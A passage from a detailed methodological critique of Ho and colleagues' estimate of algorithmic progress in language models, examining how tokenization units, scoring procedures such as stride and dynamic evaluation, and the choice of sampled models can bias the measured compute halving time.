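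Suppose that a model's loss is 10 nats higher on a rare word than on the marker that replaces it, a made-up but plausible figure. The marker replaces 4.8 per cent of the tokens in Penn Treebank, so scoring a model on text with the original words restored would raise its average loss by 0.48 nats per word, equivalent to about four and a half years of progress. On WikiText-103, where the share is 0.4 per cent, the increase would be 0.04 nats, or less than five months of progress. Researchers can avoid the mismatch by scoring every model on the version with markers, but a model trained on web pages has rarely seen such markers and will predict them badly unless it is trained further on the corpus. Either way, the later models are at a disadvantage, which makes progress look slower than it was.

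The corpora's word splitting causes a similar mismatch. WikiText puts spaces between words and punctuation, unlike the ordinary text a model may be trained on. The Megatron-LM team therefore used "detokenizers" to restore normal spacing and punctuation before scoring the test set. They kept the original word count as the denominator, to match earlier papers. According to Ho and colleagues, who cite the GPT-2 paper, reversing the splitting improves perplexity on WikiText-103 by about 10 per cent, or a year's worth of progress.

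It's debatable whether reversing the splitting gives later models an unfair advantage. The Megatron-LM detokenizers are invertible, so one can recover the original text exactly from the cleaned version, and a probability for one is a legitimate probability for the other. Older models trained on the split text, so they never had the mismatch. Reversing the splitting for web-trained models therefore seems fairer than leaving it in. The main risk is that some papers reverse it and others do not, which makes scores differ by 10 per cent for reasons unrelated to training. Counting words after the reversal introduces a different error. If the count is 10 per cent lower, a loss of 3.0 per word becomes 3.33, and perplexity rises from 20 to 28.

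Finally, standard scoring slightly overstates the total loss of a sub-word model, because the model can usually produce the same string in several ways. It could write "tokenizer" as "token" and "izer", or as "tok", "en" and "izer". The probability of the string is the sum over all the ways of cutting it, but standard scoring counts only the one that the tokenizer picks. A word-level model has only one way to cut the text, so its loss is unaffected. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argue for using the full sum. Computing it exactly is usually impractical for long texts, because the number of possible cuts grows exponentially with length, so they compared ways of estimating it. The correction is probably small for WikiText. In the studies that Schaeffer and Koyejo review, the tokenizer's own choice usually carries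 almost all of the probability, except for long, complex words and text unlike the training data.

### The vocabulary-size test

Ho and colleagues' dataset mixes tokenization schemes, so they tested whether this affects the result by adding a term γ · log(vocabulary size) to their preferred equation and refitting it. The logarithm is a natural choice because an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary has a loss of log(vocabulary size).

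| | arXiv text | NeurIPS text |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 months (95%: 4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (90%: 3.3 to 11.3) |
| With the vocabulary term | 8.0 months (95%: 4.0 to 17.1) | 5.5 months (90%: 2.6 to 11.8) |

The extra term did not improve the equation's predictions for models left out of the fit. With and without it, the mean squared error was 0.0486 in the arXiv version and 0.046 to 0.048 in the NeurIPS version. Adding the term slightly shortened the halving time in both versions, though by far less than the uncertainty. The halving time should have become longer if sub-words had inflated the estimated rate of progress and the term had captured this. Ho and colleagues conclude that the result gives some support to the view that differences in tokenization do not substantially change their findings.

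Adding a vocabulary term to the equation is a weak test of whether tokenization matters because, as the paper notes, vocabulary sizes barely vary within each corpus. In a histogram of these sizes, most models on a corpus fall into the same bar. If every model on a corpus had the same vocabulary size, the new term would just add a constant to all their losses, and the equation's existing constants for each corpus could absorb most of that. Only the minority of models with unusual vocabulary sizes provide information about tokenization's effect, so the test has little power to detect one.

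Vocabulary size is also a poor proxy for the effect of tokenization. Token perplexity is distorted by the number of tokens per word, which can differ between two vocabularies of the same size. A word-level vocabulary of 30,000 produces one token per word and replaces any word outside the vocabulary with a marker, while a sub-word vocabulary of 30,000 splits the rarer words. The vocabulary term also doesn't account for whether a paper converted its score to perplexity per word. A converted sub-word score on WikiText-103 is comparable with the older scores, but the equation would predict a different loss because the model's vocabulary is small.

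A better test would be to record the unit of every score, convert any still measured per sub-word, and refit. Many sub-word tokenizers are public, so counting their tokens on the test text would take minutes. Finding out what each paper did would be harder. Ho and colleagues chose scores that seemed roughly comparable, but the papers often left out the details needed to check.

The narrow range of vocabulary sizes weakens the test, but it also suggests that unconverted sub-word scores are a minority. If most models on Penn Treebank have vocabularies near 10,000, most of them probably use the corpus's standard word list, and their scores would then be comparable with one another.

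### The 30 per cent fall from sub-words

Ho and colleagues give a figure that seems to conflict with their reassuring test. In a table of possible inconsistencies, they write that switching to sub-word tokens can cut perplexity by about 30 per cent in an otherwise unchanged LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was standard before transformers. They expect this to appear in their data as a one-time change that may exaggerate progress from the first GPT model onwards.

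The figure comes from *Language Models with Transformers* (Wang, Li and Smola, 2019), which replaced the word vocabulary of a leading LSTM with the sub-word vocabularies of two early transformers, BERT (about 30,000 tokens) and GPT (about 40,000). The paper reports that on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 the new versions beat the original by 17.8 perplexity points with BERT's vocabulary and 10.6 with GPT's. These gains turn out to be averages over the two corpora. The test perplexities were 38.04 and 42.25 with BERT's vocabulary, an average of 40.1, and 44.92 and 49.77 with GPT's, an average of 47.3. Adding back the gains gives 57.9 in both cases, which must be the original's average. Perplexity therefore fell by 31 per cent with BERT's vocabulary and 18 per cent with GPT's, and Ho and colleagues quote the larger fall.

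Wang and colleagues measured perplexity per sub-word for the new versions and per word for the original, and they attribute the gain to the change of vocabulary. In a footnote elsewhere in the paper, they concede that sub-word and word-level perplexities are not comparable.

Little of the gain may remain once the averages are converted to word perplexity. At 1.10 tokens per word, a token perplexity of 40.1 becomes a word perplexity of about 58, which is no improvement. For GPT's vocabulary, 1.05 tokens per word is enough to cancel the gain. The actual ratios on these corpora could differ, but the lowest ratio for WikiText in the earlier table is 1.06, for a vocabulary learned from WikiText itself. BERT's and GPT's vocabularies were learned from other text and would probably split more words. The sub-word LSTMs were therefore probably no better than the original.

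The same paper also shows how easily the mistake leads to a wrong ranking. Wang and colleagues compared their largest model, with 395 million parameters, to GPT-2, and considered this fair because both use sub-words. On Penn Treebank their model had a perplexity of 31.34 and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 had 35.76, so they concluded that theirs was better. But Schaeffer and Koyejo note that OpenAI had calculated GPT-2's loss per unit of each benchmark, and Penn Treebank's unit is the word. At 1.10 tokens per word, 31.34 per token becomes about 44 per word, and GPT-2 is ahead at any ratio above 1.04.

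Their LSTM results also count against the vocabulary-size test. On Penn Treebank, perplexity fell with BERT's vocabulary, which is three times the size of the standard word list. An equation in which larger vocabularies mean higher loss would have predicted a rise.

The 30 per cent is therefore best read as the size of the error from mixing units, not as a benefit of sub-words. If perplexity falls by 10 per cent a year, a one-off fall of 30 per cent equals about 3.4 years of apparent progress (ln 0.7 / ln 0.9). This is only an illustration, because it assumes the whole field changes units at once.

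The effect of this error on the halving time depends on how many scores are wrong. Suppose that models are spread evenly over 2012 to 2023, and that some share of those from the second half of the period have perplexities that are 30 per cent too low. If the share is 100 per cent, a straight line fitted through the losses includes a false decline of about 0.049 nats a year, nearly half of the 0.105 that Ho and colleagues attribute to algorithms. Removing it would lengthen the halving time in the NeurIPS text from 6.1 months to about 11. If the share is a quarter, the corrected halving time would be about 6.9 months, and if it is a tenth, about 6.4. This rough calculation ignores the growth of models and training data over the period, which the full equation takes into account, but it suggests that unconverted scores would have to be common among the later models to change the estimate by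 more than a month or two.

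## Keeping the scoring procedure the same

Two researchers can run the same trained model on the same test text, count tokens in the same way, and still report perplexities 10 or 15 per cent apart. This happens because they differ in how much earlier text the model sees before each prediction, how they clean up the text, and whether the model keeps learning during the test. If these choices vary at random between papers, the trend gets noisier. But if researchers increasingly make choices that lower perplexity, the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too high, because the fitted equation will include the drop those choices caused.

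### Context length and stride

A transformer can process only a fixed number of tokens at once, its context length, so a longer text has to be split. Scoring separate chunks takes the least compute. In an example from *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), a 4,500-token document and a context length of 2,048 give two full chunks and a short third one. If one chunk ends with "the prime minister of New" and the next begins with "Zealand", the model has to predict "Zealand" without any earlier text. Press, Smith and Lewis (2020), in *Shortformer*, call this the early token curse. Half the predictions in 128-token chunks have fewer than 64 tokens of earlier text, compared with only about 6 per cent in 1,024-token chunks.

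A sliding window reduces the problem. With a context length of 1,024 and a stride of 512, the window moves forward 512 tokens at a time and the scorer counts only predictions for the new tokens. After the first window, every prediction has at least 512 tokens before it. Smaller strides give more context but need more computation.

Press and colleagues trained one transformer design at several context lengths and scored each model both ways on WikiText-103's development set, which is separate from the test set.

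| Context length | Perplexity, separate chunks | Perplexity, stride of 1 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 23.81 | 19.76 | 17% |
| 512 | 20.10 | 18.41 | 8% |
| 1,024 | 19.11 | 17.97 | 6% |
| 3,072 | 18.65 | 17.92 | 4% |

Ho and colleagues put the effect of stride at about 10 per cent at realistic settings, citing Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*. But in that guide's example, halving the stride from 1,024 to 512 lowers GPT-2 Large's perplexity on WikiText-2 by 15 per cent, from 19.44 to 16.44. The guide also says that 19.44 is close to the 19.93 in the GPT-2 paper, but the guide's figure is per sub-word and the paper's is per word. At 1.1 tokens per word, 19.44 would become about 26.

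Ho and colleagues think that strides grew as models became larger and more expensive to run. Longer strides would raise the perplexities of later models and make progress look slower than it was.

### Text clean-up

WikiText puts spaces before punctuation marks, as in "the cast , which". This worsens the scores of models trained on web pages, where the usual form is "the cast, which". Ho and colleagues estimate that undoing this spacing improves scores on WikiText-103 by about 10 per cent.

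Their source is the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which reports improvements of 2.5 to 5 perplexity points. GPT-2 scored 17.48 on WikiText-103 after the clean-up. If the range applies to that corpus, perplexity fell by 13 to 22 per cent, so 10 per cent looks a bit low.

### Adaptation during the test

In dynamic evaluation, the model keeps training on the test text. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, cut the text into segments of five words. The model predicts a segment, the scorer records the loss, and a small training step adjusts the model's parameters before the next segment. If an article keeps mentioning a little-known footballer, the model predicts the name badly at first and then better each time.

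This is not cheating, since the model learns only from words it has already predicted. Graves (2013), in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, argued that it makes for a fairer comparison with compression programs, which also see all their data just once. But a dynamic score and an ordinary one measure different things, and the gap varies enormously:

| Model | Test text | Ordinary | Dynamic | Fall |
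|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early recurrent network | Penn Treebank | 124.7 | 123.2 | 1% |
| AWD-LSTM (2017) | Penn Treebank | 57.7 | 51.1 | 11% |
| AWD-LSTM (2017) | WikiText-2 | 66.1 | 44.3 | 33% |
| Transformer-XL (2019) | WikiText-103 | 18.1 | 16.4 | 9% |

The first row comes from *genCNN* (2015), the next two from the 2017 paper, and the last from *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019). The gain on WikiText-2 is so large partly because its articles are in their original order, so topics and names recur.

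Ho and colleagues write that run-time adaptation sometimes has effects similar to the 10 per cent from clean-up. They cite *Neuro-Symbolic Language Modeling with Automaton-augmented Retrieval* (2022), but that paper is about retrieval, which they exclude from their analysis. They do not list dynamic evaluation among their exclusions, so the data may include some dynamic scores. An AWD-LSTM entered with its dynamic score of 44.3 instead of 66.1 would appear almost four years ahead of its time, at the Ho et al. rate of 10 per cent a year.

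### Is the drift too small to matter?

Ho and colleagues expect most of these differences to act as noise. If scoring choices unrelated to date typically shift losses by 0.1 nats, removing this noise would reduce the preferred equation's error in predicting a model's loss from about 0.22 nats to 0.19. The confidence interval would be roughly a tenth narrower, and the central estimate would not change on average.

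Drift in scoring procedures biases the estimated trend. Ho and colleagues concede that researchers may have adopted more favourable procedures over time, but argue that a 10 per cent fall in perplexity every year is much larger than year-to-year changes in scoring could plausibly explain. This is a good argument against any one of the changes above explaining the trend, because a one-off 10 per cent reduction would account for only one year of it.

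It is weaker if several changes push the same way, or if the data cover fewer years than the dates suggest. Ho and colleagues describe their data as sparse before 2017, so much of the evidence comes from about six years. The table shows what the NeurIPS halving time of 6.1 months would become after removing the false progress:

| False progress | Gradual, over 11 years | Sudden, midway through 11 years | Gradual, over 6 years | Sudden, midway through 6 years |
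|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 10% change | 6.7 months | 7.1 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| Three 10% changes | 8.4 months | 10.3 | 12.2 | 24.4 |

These are rough figures. They assume that each change affects every score, that models are spread evenly over the period, and that model size and training data stay the same.

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for the Ho et al. data, because the changes don't all bias the estimate in the same direction. Clean-up partly corrects a handicap, and larger strides would hide progress. Sliding windows were also in use early. According to Press and colleagues, the oldest GPT-style transformer in the data, by Baevski and Auli (2018), used a stride of 512 with a context length of 3,072. And if dynamic evaluation was most popular around 2017 and 2018, it lowered perplexities in the earlier part of the data, which flattens the trend.

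Still, favourable changes to scoring can accumulate quickly when people compete on a score. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) analyses a six-week OpenAI contest to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes. The best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058 bits per byte. Scoring the text with a sliding window instead of in separate chunks accounted for 0.032 of this fall, or 19 per cent, without any change to the model. That switch came in the first five days and made up about 30 per cent of the gain in that period. Entrants later added training on the test text, and in the last week they were still fixing an error in how the scoring code handled the starts of documents. A contest rewards such changes more strongly than ordinary research does, but authors who want to report a record perplexity have a similar incentive.

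### The 10 to 60 per cent from longer contexts

This defence is weakest for context length. Ho and colleagues estimate that the yearly drop in loss from longer contexts was 10 to 60 per cent as large as the drop from algorithmic progress. Their equation has no term for context length, so their measure of algorithmic progress already includes any such gain. If none of that gain counted as real progress, the halving time would rise from 6.1 months to between 6.8 and 15 months.

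They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It starts from a formula that Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, fitted to versions of Meta's Llama 2 that they had trained further on long texts:

L(c) = (α/c)^β + γ

Here c is the context length and γ is the loss that would remain with unlimited context. For the 70-billion-parameter model, doubling c multiplies the first term by about 0.7. Ho and colleagues put each year's typical context length into the formula and found that loss fell by a few per cent a year. They then divided this by the yearly fall they attribute to algorithms. A similar formula from a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues gave similar results.

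The range is so wide because the answer depends heavily on where models start and how fast contexts grow. Suppose that the first term is 0.2 nats at 512 tokens (an invented figure) and that context length doubles every year. The first doubling saves 0.06 nats, or 57 per cent of the 0.105 nats that Ho and colleagues credit to algorithms each year. The fourth saves 0.021 nats, or 20 per cent, and the sixth 0.010 nats, or 10 per cent. The context length of OpenAI's models doubled four times in five years, from 512 tokens in 2018 to 8,192 in the first GPT-4 in 2023 (*The Context Length Observation*, 2023).

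There are other reasons to treat the range as a guess:

- Xiong and colleagues found that smaller models gain less from context, and most models in the Ho et al. data are far smaller than Llama 2 70B.
- The many recurrent networks in the data carry a running summary of the text forward and have no fixed window.
- WikiText's test articles average about 4,100 tokens, so a much longer context mostly adds unrelated articles.
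- A model's maximum context length is not necessarily the one that researchers used to score it.

### Artefact or real progress?

The results from Press and colleagues are the best evidence that the gain from longer context is largely a scoring artefact. Going from 512 to 3,072 tokens lowers perplexity by 7 per cent when the text is scored in separate chunks, but by under 3 per cent with a sliding window, so more than half of the apparent gain came from having fewer chunk boundaries. With a sliding window, going from 1,024 to 3,072 tokens makes almost no difference. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) likewise attributes the gain from longer inputs with ALiBi, a method for handling inputs longer than those in training, largely to avoiding the early token curse, the poor predictions at the start of a chunk where the model has little context.

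However, models needed new methods to use the extra text. Xiong and colleagues found that Llama 2's original design could not make effective use of more than 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, even after much more training on long texts. They had to change how the model encodes the positions of tokens before their models kept improving up to 32,768 tokens. The new encoding improved perplexity by only 3.4 per cent on books and 0.8 per cent on Wikipedia, though. Longer context also does not always help. In small experiments in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025), loss rose once the context passed an optimal length, which grew with the amount of training data.

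A reasonable rule is to count as progress only the part of a gain that remains when every prediction has close to the full context, and to treat the rest as an artefact. On the numbers from Press and colleagues, this rule would remove more than half of the context effect. However, their model is a 2018 design, and later models may use long contexts better.

Even a real gain may not belong in the estimate if the question is how much compute it takes to train a model for short texts. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) addresses this by fitting one scaling law to ordinary validation loss and another to a measure of long-context ability. Researchers could do the same with a dataset of published models.

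### What to record, and re-scoring old models

For each score, a dataset should record:

- the exact version of the test text and any clean-up
- the unit of the loss (per word, sub-word or byte)
- the context length in training and in scoring
- the stride
- whether the model adapted to the test text or used a cache
- whether the score comes from the original paper, a later one or a new run

Recording only "sliding window" is too vague because the stride affects how much context each prediction gets. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) uses a stride of a quarter of the window, which gives predictions about seven-eighths of the full context on average. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) uses strides of less than a hundredth of the window, so nearly every prediction gets almost the full context. The source of a score also matters because papers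 can report different results for the same design. Krause and colleagues list the Baevski and Auli transformer at 20.5 on the WikiText-103 test set, while Press and colleagues give 18.70 for their baseline of the same design. This 9 per cent gap is equivalent to nearly a year of progress.

Many papers omit these details, so it is better to rerun old models under one procedure. This takes little compute if the trained model is still available. Press and colleagues found that scoring their 3,072-token model with a stride of 512 gave the same perplexity as a stride of 1 and was 500 times faster. At the speeds they report, scoring the WikiText-103 test set would take under two minutes instead of nearly 14 hours.

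Re-scoring even some of the models would measure the drift directly, as the trend over time in the gap between published and new losses. If those gaps vary by about 0.1 nats, 40 models spread evenly over 11 years would give an estimate of the drift with a standard error of about 0.005 nats a year, or 5 per cent of the estimated rate of progress. Finding enough early models would be the hard part, because the trained versions of many small recurrent networks are probably lost and someone would have to retrain them.

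Re-scoring also doesn't correct for differences in training effort. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis and colleagues (2017) retrained an older recurrent design with careful tuning. A version with 10 million parameters beat the published 24-million-parameter version on Penn Treebank.

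## Deciding which models to include

Even when scores are perfectly comparable, researchers can find very different rates of progress if they include different models. One might include every published model, another only the models that set records, and a third only the model that reached each score with the least compute.

### Typical practice and two frontiers

A sample of all published models shows how much less compute a typical model needs to reach a given score than a typical model did some years earlier. The models with the best scores of their date make up the performance frontier, the natural sample for forecasting the most capable systems. The models that reach a given score with the least compute make up the efficiency frontier, which shows how soon a developer with a small budget could match an earlier record.

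Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give figures for all three. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression predicts the log-odds of a model's score from the logarithm of its training compute, its release period and its developer. In the full sample, multiplying compute by ten raises the log-odds by 0.789, and a release in the last of three periods instead of the first raises them by 0.692. Better methods therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every seven months.

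The table shows the same calculation for other samples from the same data. Mertens and colleagues report the 7.5×, 50× and 8,000× figures, and the others follow from their coefficients.

| Sample | Fall in the compute needed for a given score |
|---|---|
| All 809 models | 7.5× |
| 122 models from ten major developers | 2.2× |
| The 61 of these with the least compute | 1.7× |
| The 61 of these with the most compute | 51× |
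| Smallest model to score 15%, major developers | about 50× |
| Smallest model to score 15%, all developers | about 8,000× |
| Best model of the first period and of the last | 0.3× (a rise) |

Much of this spread is noise. The gains of 2.2× and 1.7× are statistically indistinguishable from no progress. The 51× comes from dividing by a small compute coefficient, 0.467, which may be too low. The compute of several large models is known only from outside estimates, and errors in a variable push its coefficient towards zero. The 7.5× is also odd, because all of it had appeared by the middle period. The full sample also has many near-duplicates, with 770 of its entries being versions of 211 base models.

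The bottom row compares Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between them, which should have raised the log-odds by 2.9, but they rose by only 2.5. GPT-4.5 therefore used about three times the compute that a model as efficient as Llama 2 would have needed. This doesn't mean that methods got worse, because GPT-4.5's compute is an outside estimate. If that estimate is ten times too high, the threefold loss becomes a threefold gain, so results from a sample of record-setting models can depend heavily on one guess.

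A different weakness of the efficiency frontier is that a model's recorded compute can be incomplete. The 50-fold fall is measured from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and Mertens and colleagues attribute only about half of it, on a logarithmic scale, to progress that all developers shared, and the other half to Nvidia's higher efficiency as a developer. But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the result on that model's outputs. The recorded 10^21.4 FLOP, enough to train a model of Minitron 4B's size on about 100 billion tokens, covers only this last stage and not the training of the original model.

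The most compute-efficient model also tends to be more efficient when there are more models to choose from. Among models from the same major developer and period, one at the 90th percentile is 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the best of ten models is on average about 9 times as efficient as a typical one, and the best of a hundred about 38 times. If releases grew from ten a year to a hundred, the efficiency frontier would therefore move by a factor of four even if methods didn't improve.

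The two frontiers can also give fairly similar estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. It estimated that compute requirements fell about 6× a year among the most capable models and about 9× a year among the most efficient ones, or halving times of 4.6 and 3.8 months.

### From 410 models to about 230

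The sample behind the eight-month estimate is the closest to typical practice, but it is not a random sample of it. Researchers seldom publish failures, and Ho and colleagues describe their models as historically close to the state of the art.

They searched for papers that reported perplexity on Penn Treebank or WikiText. If a paper had a single model, they included it. From papers with several, they included only models that were trained or tested on a different corpus, differed drastically in size, or used a significantly different algorithm. They left out minor variants with the same number of parameters. From papers with ten or more models, they included only some, preferring the model with the lowest perplexity in each category, a figure papers often print in bold.

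Choosing each paper's best model slightly overstates the paper's typical performance, but this biases the trend only if the advantage grows over time. Suppose that a paper's variants differ at random by about 0.02 nats. The best of ten is then about 0.03 nats below the average. If papers had gone from one variant to ten over 11 years, this would add about 0.003 nats a year of false progress, or 3 per cent of the estimated rate.

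Ho and colleagues collected roughly 410 models, of which 370 had enough information and about 231 were left for analysis. They also kept at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 models according to the main text and about 35 according to an appendix. Both versions of the paper contain this discrepancy. If the 231 models were counted before this step, the fit used about 181 or 196. However, the processed data contained 230 models, so 231 may already be the count after this step.

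The limit is three models per paper because models from the same paper share code, training text and scoring choices, so their errors are similar. The paper on Meta's OPT models alone supplied 14 entries. Ho and colleagues estimate that errors within a paper have a correlation of about 0.45. At that correlation, n models give roughly as much information about an average as n/(1 + 0.45(n − 1)) independent ones, which is 1.6 for three models and 2.0 for fourteen. An ordinary fit would treat all fourteen as independent, so its interval would be too narrow.

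But the limit also discards useful data. The OPT models came out together, used much the same methods and differ mainly in size, so comparing them shows the effect of scale with no contribution from time. As an alternative, Ho and colleagues kept every model and estimated the correlation as part of the fit:

| | Three models per paper | All models, with correlation |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv text | 8.4 months (95%: 4.5 to 14.3) | 8.1 months (95%: 2.9 to 13.8) |
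| NeurIPS text | 6.1 months (90%: 3.3 to 11.3) | 4.5 months (90%: 1.5 to 9.9) |

They call these results consistent, which is fair given the wide intervals. Still, in the later version the choice of models raises the central estimate from 3.9× to 6.3× a year.

### Excluded types of model

Ho and colleagues exclude five types of model because they expect them to scale differently, and in particular to need a different balance of parameters and data:

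- retrieval models, which look up passages in a stored collection of text while predicting
- compressed or pruned models, which developers shrink after training
- models from neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many candidate designs
- distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger trained model
- cache models, which raise the probability of words that appeared recently in the test text

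For all the excluded models except cache models, N and D omit a resource that the developer had to provide. A retrieval model's text collection is not counted among its parameters, and a distilled model's training compute does not include its teacher's. These models therefore look more efficient than they are, and including them would make progress look faster if they became more common over time. Ho and colleagues do not report an estimate that includes them.

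Which models to exclude is not always clear, because researchers who tune a design by hand also train many versions, and nobody counts that compute either. Whether to exclude distilled models also depends on the question. If the question is how much compute it takes to reach a capability for the first time, the teacher's compute belongs in the total. For a company that already has the teacher, the compute used to train the smaller model alone may be the right number.

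Including distilled models made little difference in the one dataset where researchers tried both options. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that compute requirements fell by about 6× a year without distilled models and 5× with them. This is a weak test, because including them also added a model family, and distilled models are rarely the most capable at the time of their release. The team also had trouble telling which models were distilled, because AI companies often don't disclose it.

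### How far the sample speaks for the largest models

Most of the models with known compute used less than 10^22 FLOP. According to Ho and colleagues, a frontier model at the time of their paper used 10^25 FLOP, a thousand times that threshold. Mertens and colleagues use an estimate for GPT-4.5 that is about 400,000 times the threshold.

Applying the halving time to the largest models means extending a curve into a range where the data barely constrain its shape. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, loss falls roughly as compute to the power −1/20. The 2020 scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues has nearly the same exponent, −0.048, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents of around −0.3. Ho and colleagues point out that the three curves have similar slopes across most of their data but diverge strongly below about 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP and above 10^22 FLOP. Their sample is therefore not enough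 to determine which curve is right for the largest models.

Some evidence suggests that progress has been faster at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithmic progress over about a decade could be as little as 20×, compared with the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues extrapolated. If gains grow with compute, a sample of mostly small models understates progress for the largest. On the other hand, the methods in the sample that stop a network memorising a tiny training set do little for large models. The eight-month figure is most reliable for research-scale models.

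### Why a frontier-only sample can fail

The compute used to train frontier models has grown so steadily that a model's date almost determines its compute. If a study includes only each year's frontier models, a regression therefore cannot reliably separate the effect of date from the effect of compute.

Suppose that compute C grows exponentially, so that ln C = kt, where t is time in years and C is measured relative to the starting year. Suppose also that loss falls by a for each unit of ln C and by g for each year of better methods:

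L = L₀ − a·ln C − g·t

Substituting kt for ln C gives

L = L₀ − (ak + g)·t

The slope of loss against time is ak + g. Even a very precise measurement of this sum doesn't show how much comes from ak and how much from g, but the halving time, a·ln 2/g, depends entirely on that split.

For example, suppose that compute doubles every six months and frontier loss falls by 0.21 nats a year. Every row of this table fits those facts exactly:

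| Fall in loss per doubling of compute | Yearly fall from compute | Yearly fall from algorithms | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 nats | 0.06 | 0.15 | 2.4 months |
| 0.05 nats | 0.10 | 0.11 | 5.5 months |
| 0.07 nats | 0.14 | 0.07 | 12 months |
| 0.105 nats | 0.21 | 0 | no progress |

Adding more models from the same line would not help. Real frontier models don't lie exactly on a line, so g can be estimated, but only imprecisely. Compared with no correlation, a correlation of r between date and log compute multiplies the standard error of g by 1/√(1 − r²), which is 1.7 at r = 0.8, 3.2 at 0.95 and 7 at 0.99. Ho and colleagues list this correlation among the limitations of their data.

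Small models from later years help separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. A 2022 model trained with a 2016 compute budget shows what six years of better methods achieved, and the Ho et al. sample has many such small models. This works only if the small models used methods as good as those of large models from the same period. If academic groups with small budgets were still using older designs, their models would score worse than their dates suggest. The regression would then count gains from newer methods as gains from compute, and underestimate algorithmic progress. A similar problem arises if developers spend more compute on the methods that work best.

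Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by measuring the effect of compute within families of models that share a training recipe and differ in size. They then applied that effect to the frontier models and attributed the remaining improvement to algorithms. The results vary a lot with the method:

| How they estimated the effect of compute | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time |
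|---|---|---|
| Within the LLaMA family | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Within the LLaMA 2 family | 4× | 6.0 months |
| Within the Llama 3.1 family | 20× | 2.8 months |
| Average of the three families | 6× | 4.6 months |
| Across all models, ignoring date | 2.7× | 8.4 months |
| Regression on compute and date together | 20× | 2.8 months |

The 2.7× figure is probably too low. Later models have both more compute and better methods, so a line fitted through all of them attributes the gains from both to compute. The family method is better in principle, but each family has only four models, and the team could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs so much from the others.

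### Matching later models to one reference model

Ho and colleagues checked their equation with a direct method, matching later models to a well-known one. This method is also sensitive to the choice of models. The fourth column of the table divides the width of the accepted range by 0.105 nats, the yearly gain they attribute to algorithms.

| Reference model | Version | Losses accepted as a match (nats) | Width in years of progress | Halving time |
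|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | arXiv | 2.87 to 3.06 | 1.8 | 14.9 months |
| GPT-2 | arXiv | 2.79 to 2.93 | 1.3 | 5.9 months |
| Gopher | arXiv | 1.87 to 2.32 | 4.3 | 6.9 months |
| Megatron-LM | NeurIPS | 2.87 to 3.06 | 1.8 | 11.7 months |
| ALiBi | NeurIPS | about 2.72 to 3.09 | 3.5 | 16.6 months |

The NeurIPS text gives the ALiBi range as 1.18 to 1.34. In nats this would mean a perplexity below 4, which is far too low for such a model. The values are probably base-10 logarithms, and the table converts them. The Megatron-LM range corresponds to perplexities of about 18 to 21, so the reference must be to the smallest Megatron-LM, which has 355 million parameters. The 8.3-billion-parameter version scored 10.8.

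The matches are loose because the method treats two models at opposite ends of the Gopher range as equally good, even though they differ by as much as four years of algorithmic progress. Each NeurIPS trend is also based on only six or seven labelled models, and three models appear in both trends.

The choice of reference model matters even more. In the arXiv text, the ranges for Megatron-LM and GPT-2 overlap, but the halving times differ by a factor of 2.5. A likely reason is that GPT-2 scored unusually poorly on WikiText for its compute, and later models could match that score with little compute just by including Wikipedia in their training data. If a reference model used compute inefficiently for its date, progress in the following years will look rapid.

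This method becomes even less stable when it keeps only models that used less compute than any earlier match. Ho, Denain and colleagues did this within narrow bands of capability and found that compute fell by between 2× and 400× per year, with a median of about 10×. Moving one band up by a third of its width changed the result from 300× to 10×. They also give the extreme example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair would give an improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million times, per year.

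### Recurrent networks, transformers and cut-off years

The move to transformers was one large change. To estimate how fast progress was without it, Ho and colleagues refitted their equation to the non-transformers alone, roughly half the data. In the arXiv text, the median halving time was 8.8 months, with a 95 per cent interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. The NeurIPS text gives only a 90 per cent interval, from −11.7 to 8.0 months. Both intervals include negative values, so even the direction of the trend is uncertain from the non-transformers alone.

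These intervals are also hard to read, because a halving time is the inverse of a rate. As the rate of progress approaches zero, the halving time grows without limit, and if progress gives way to slow decline, the halving time becomes a large negative number. Slow progress and slow decline are therefore at opposite ends of the scale, even though they are nearly the same result. An interval for the number of halvings per year would avoid this problem.

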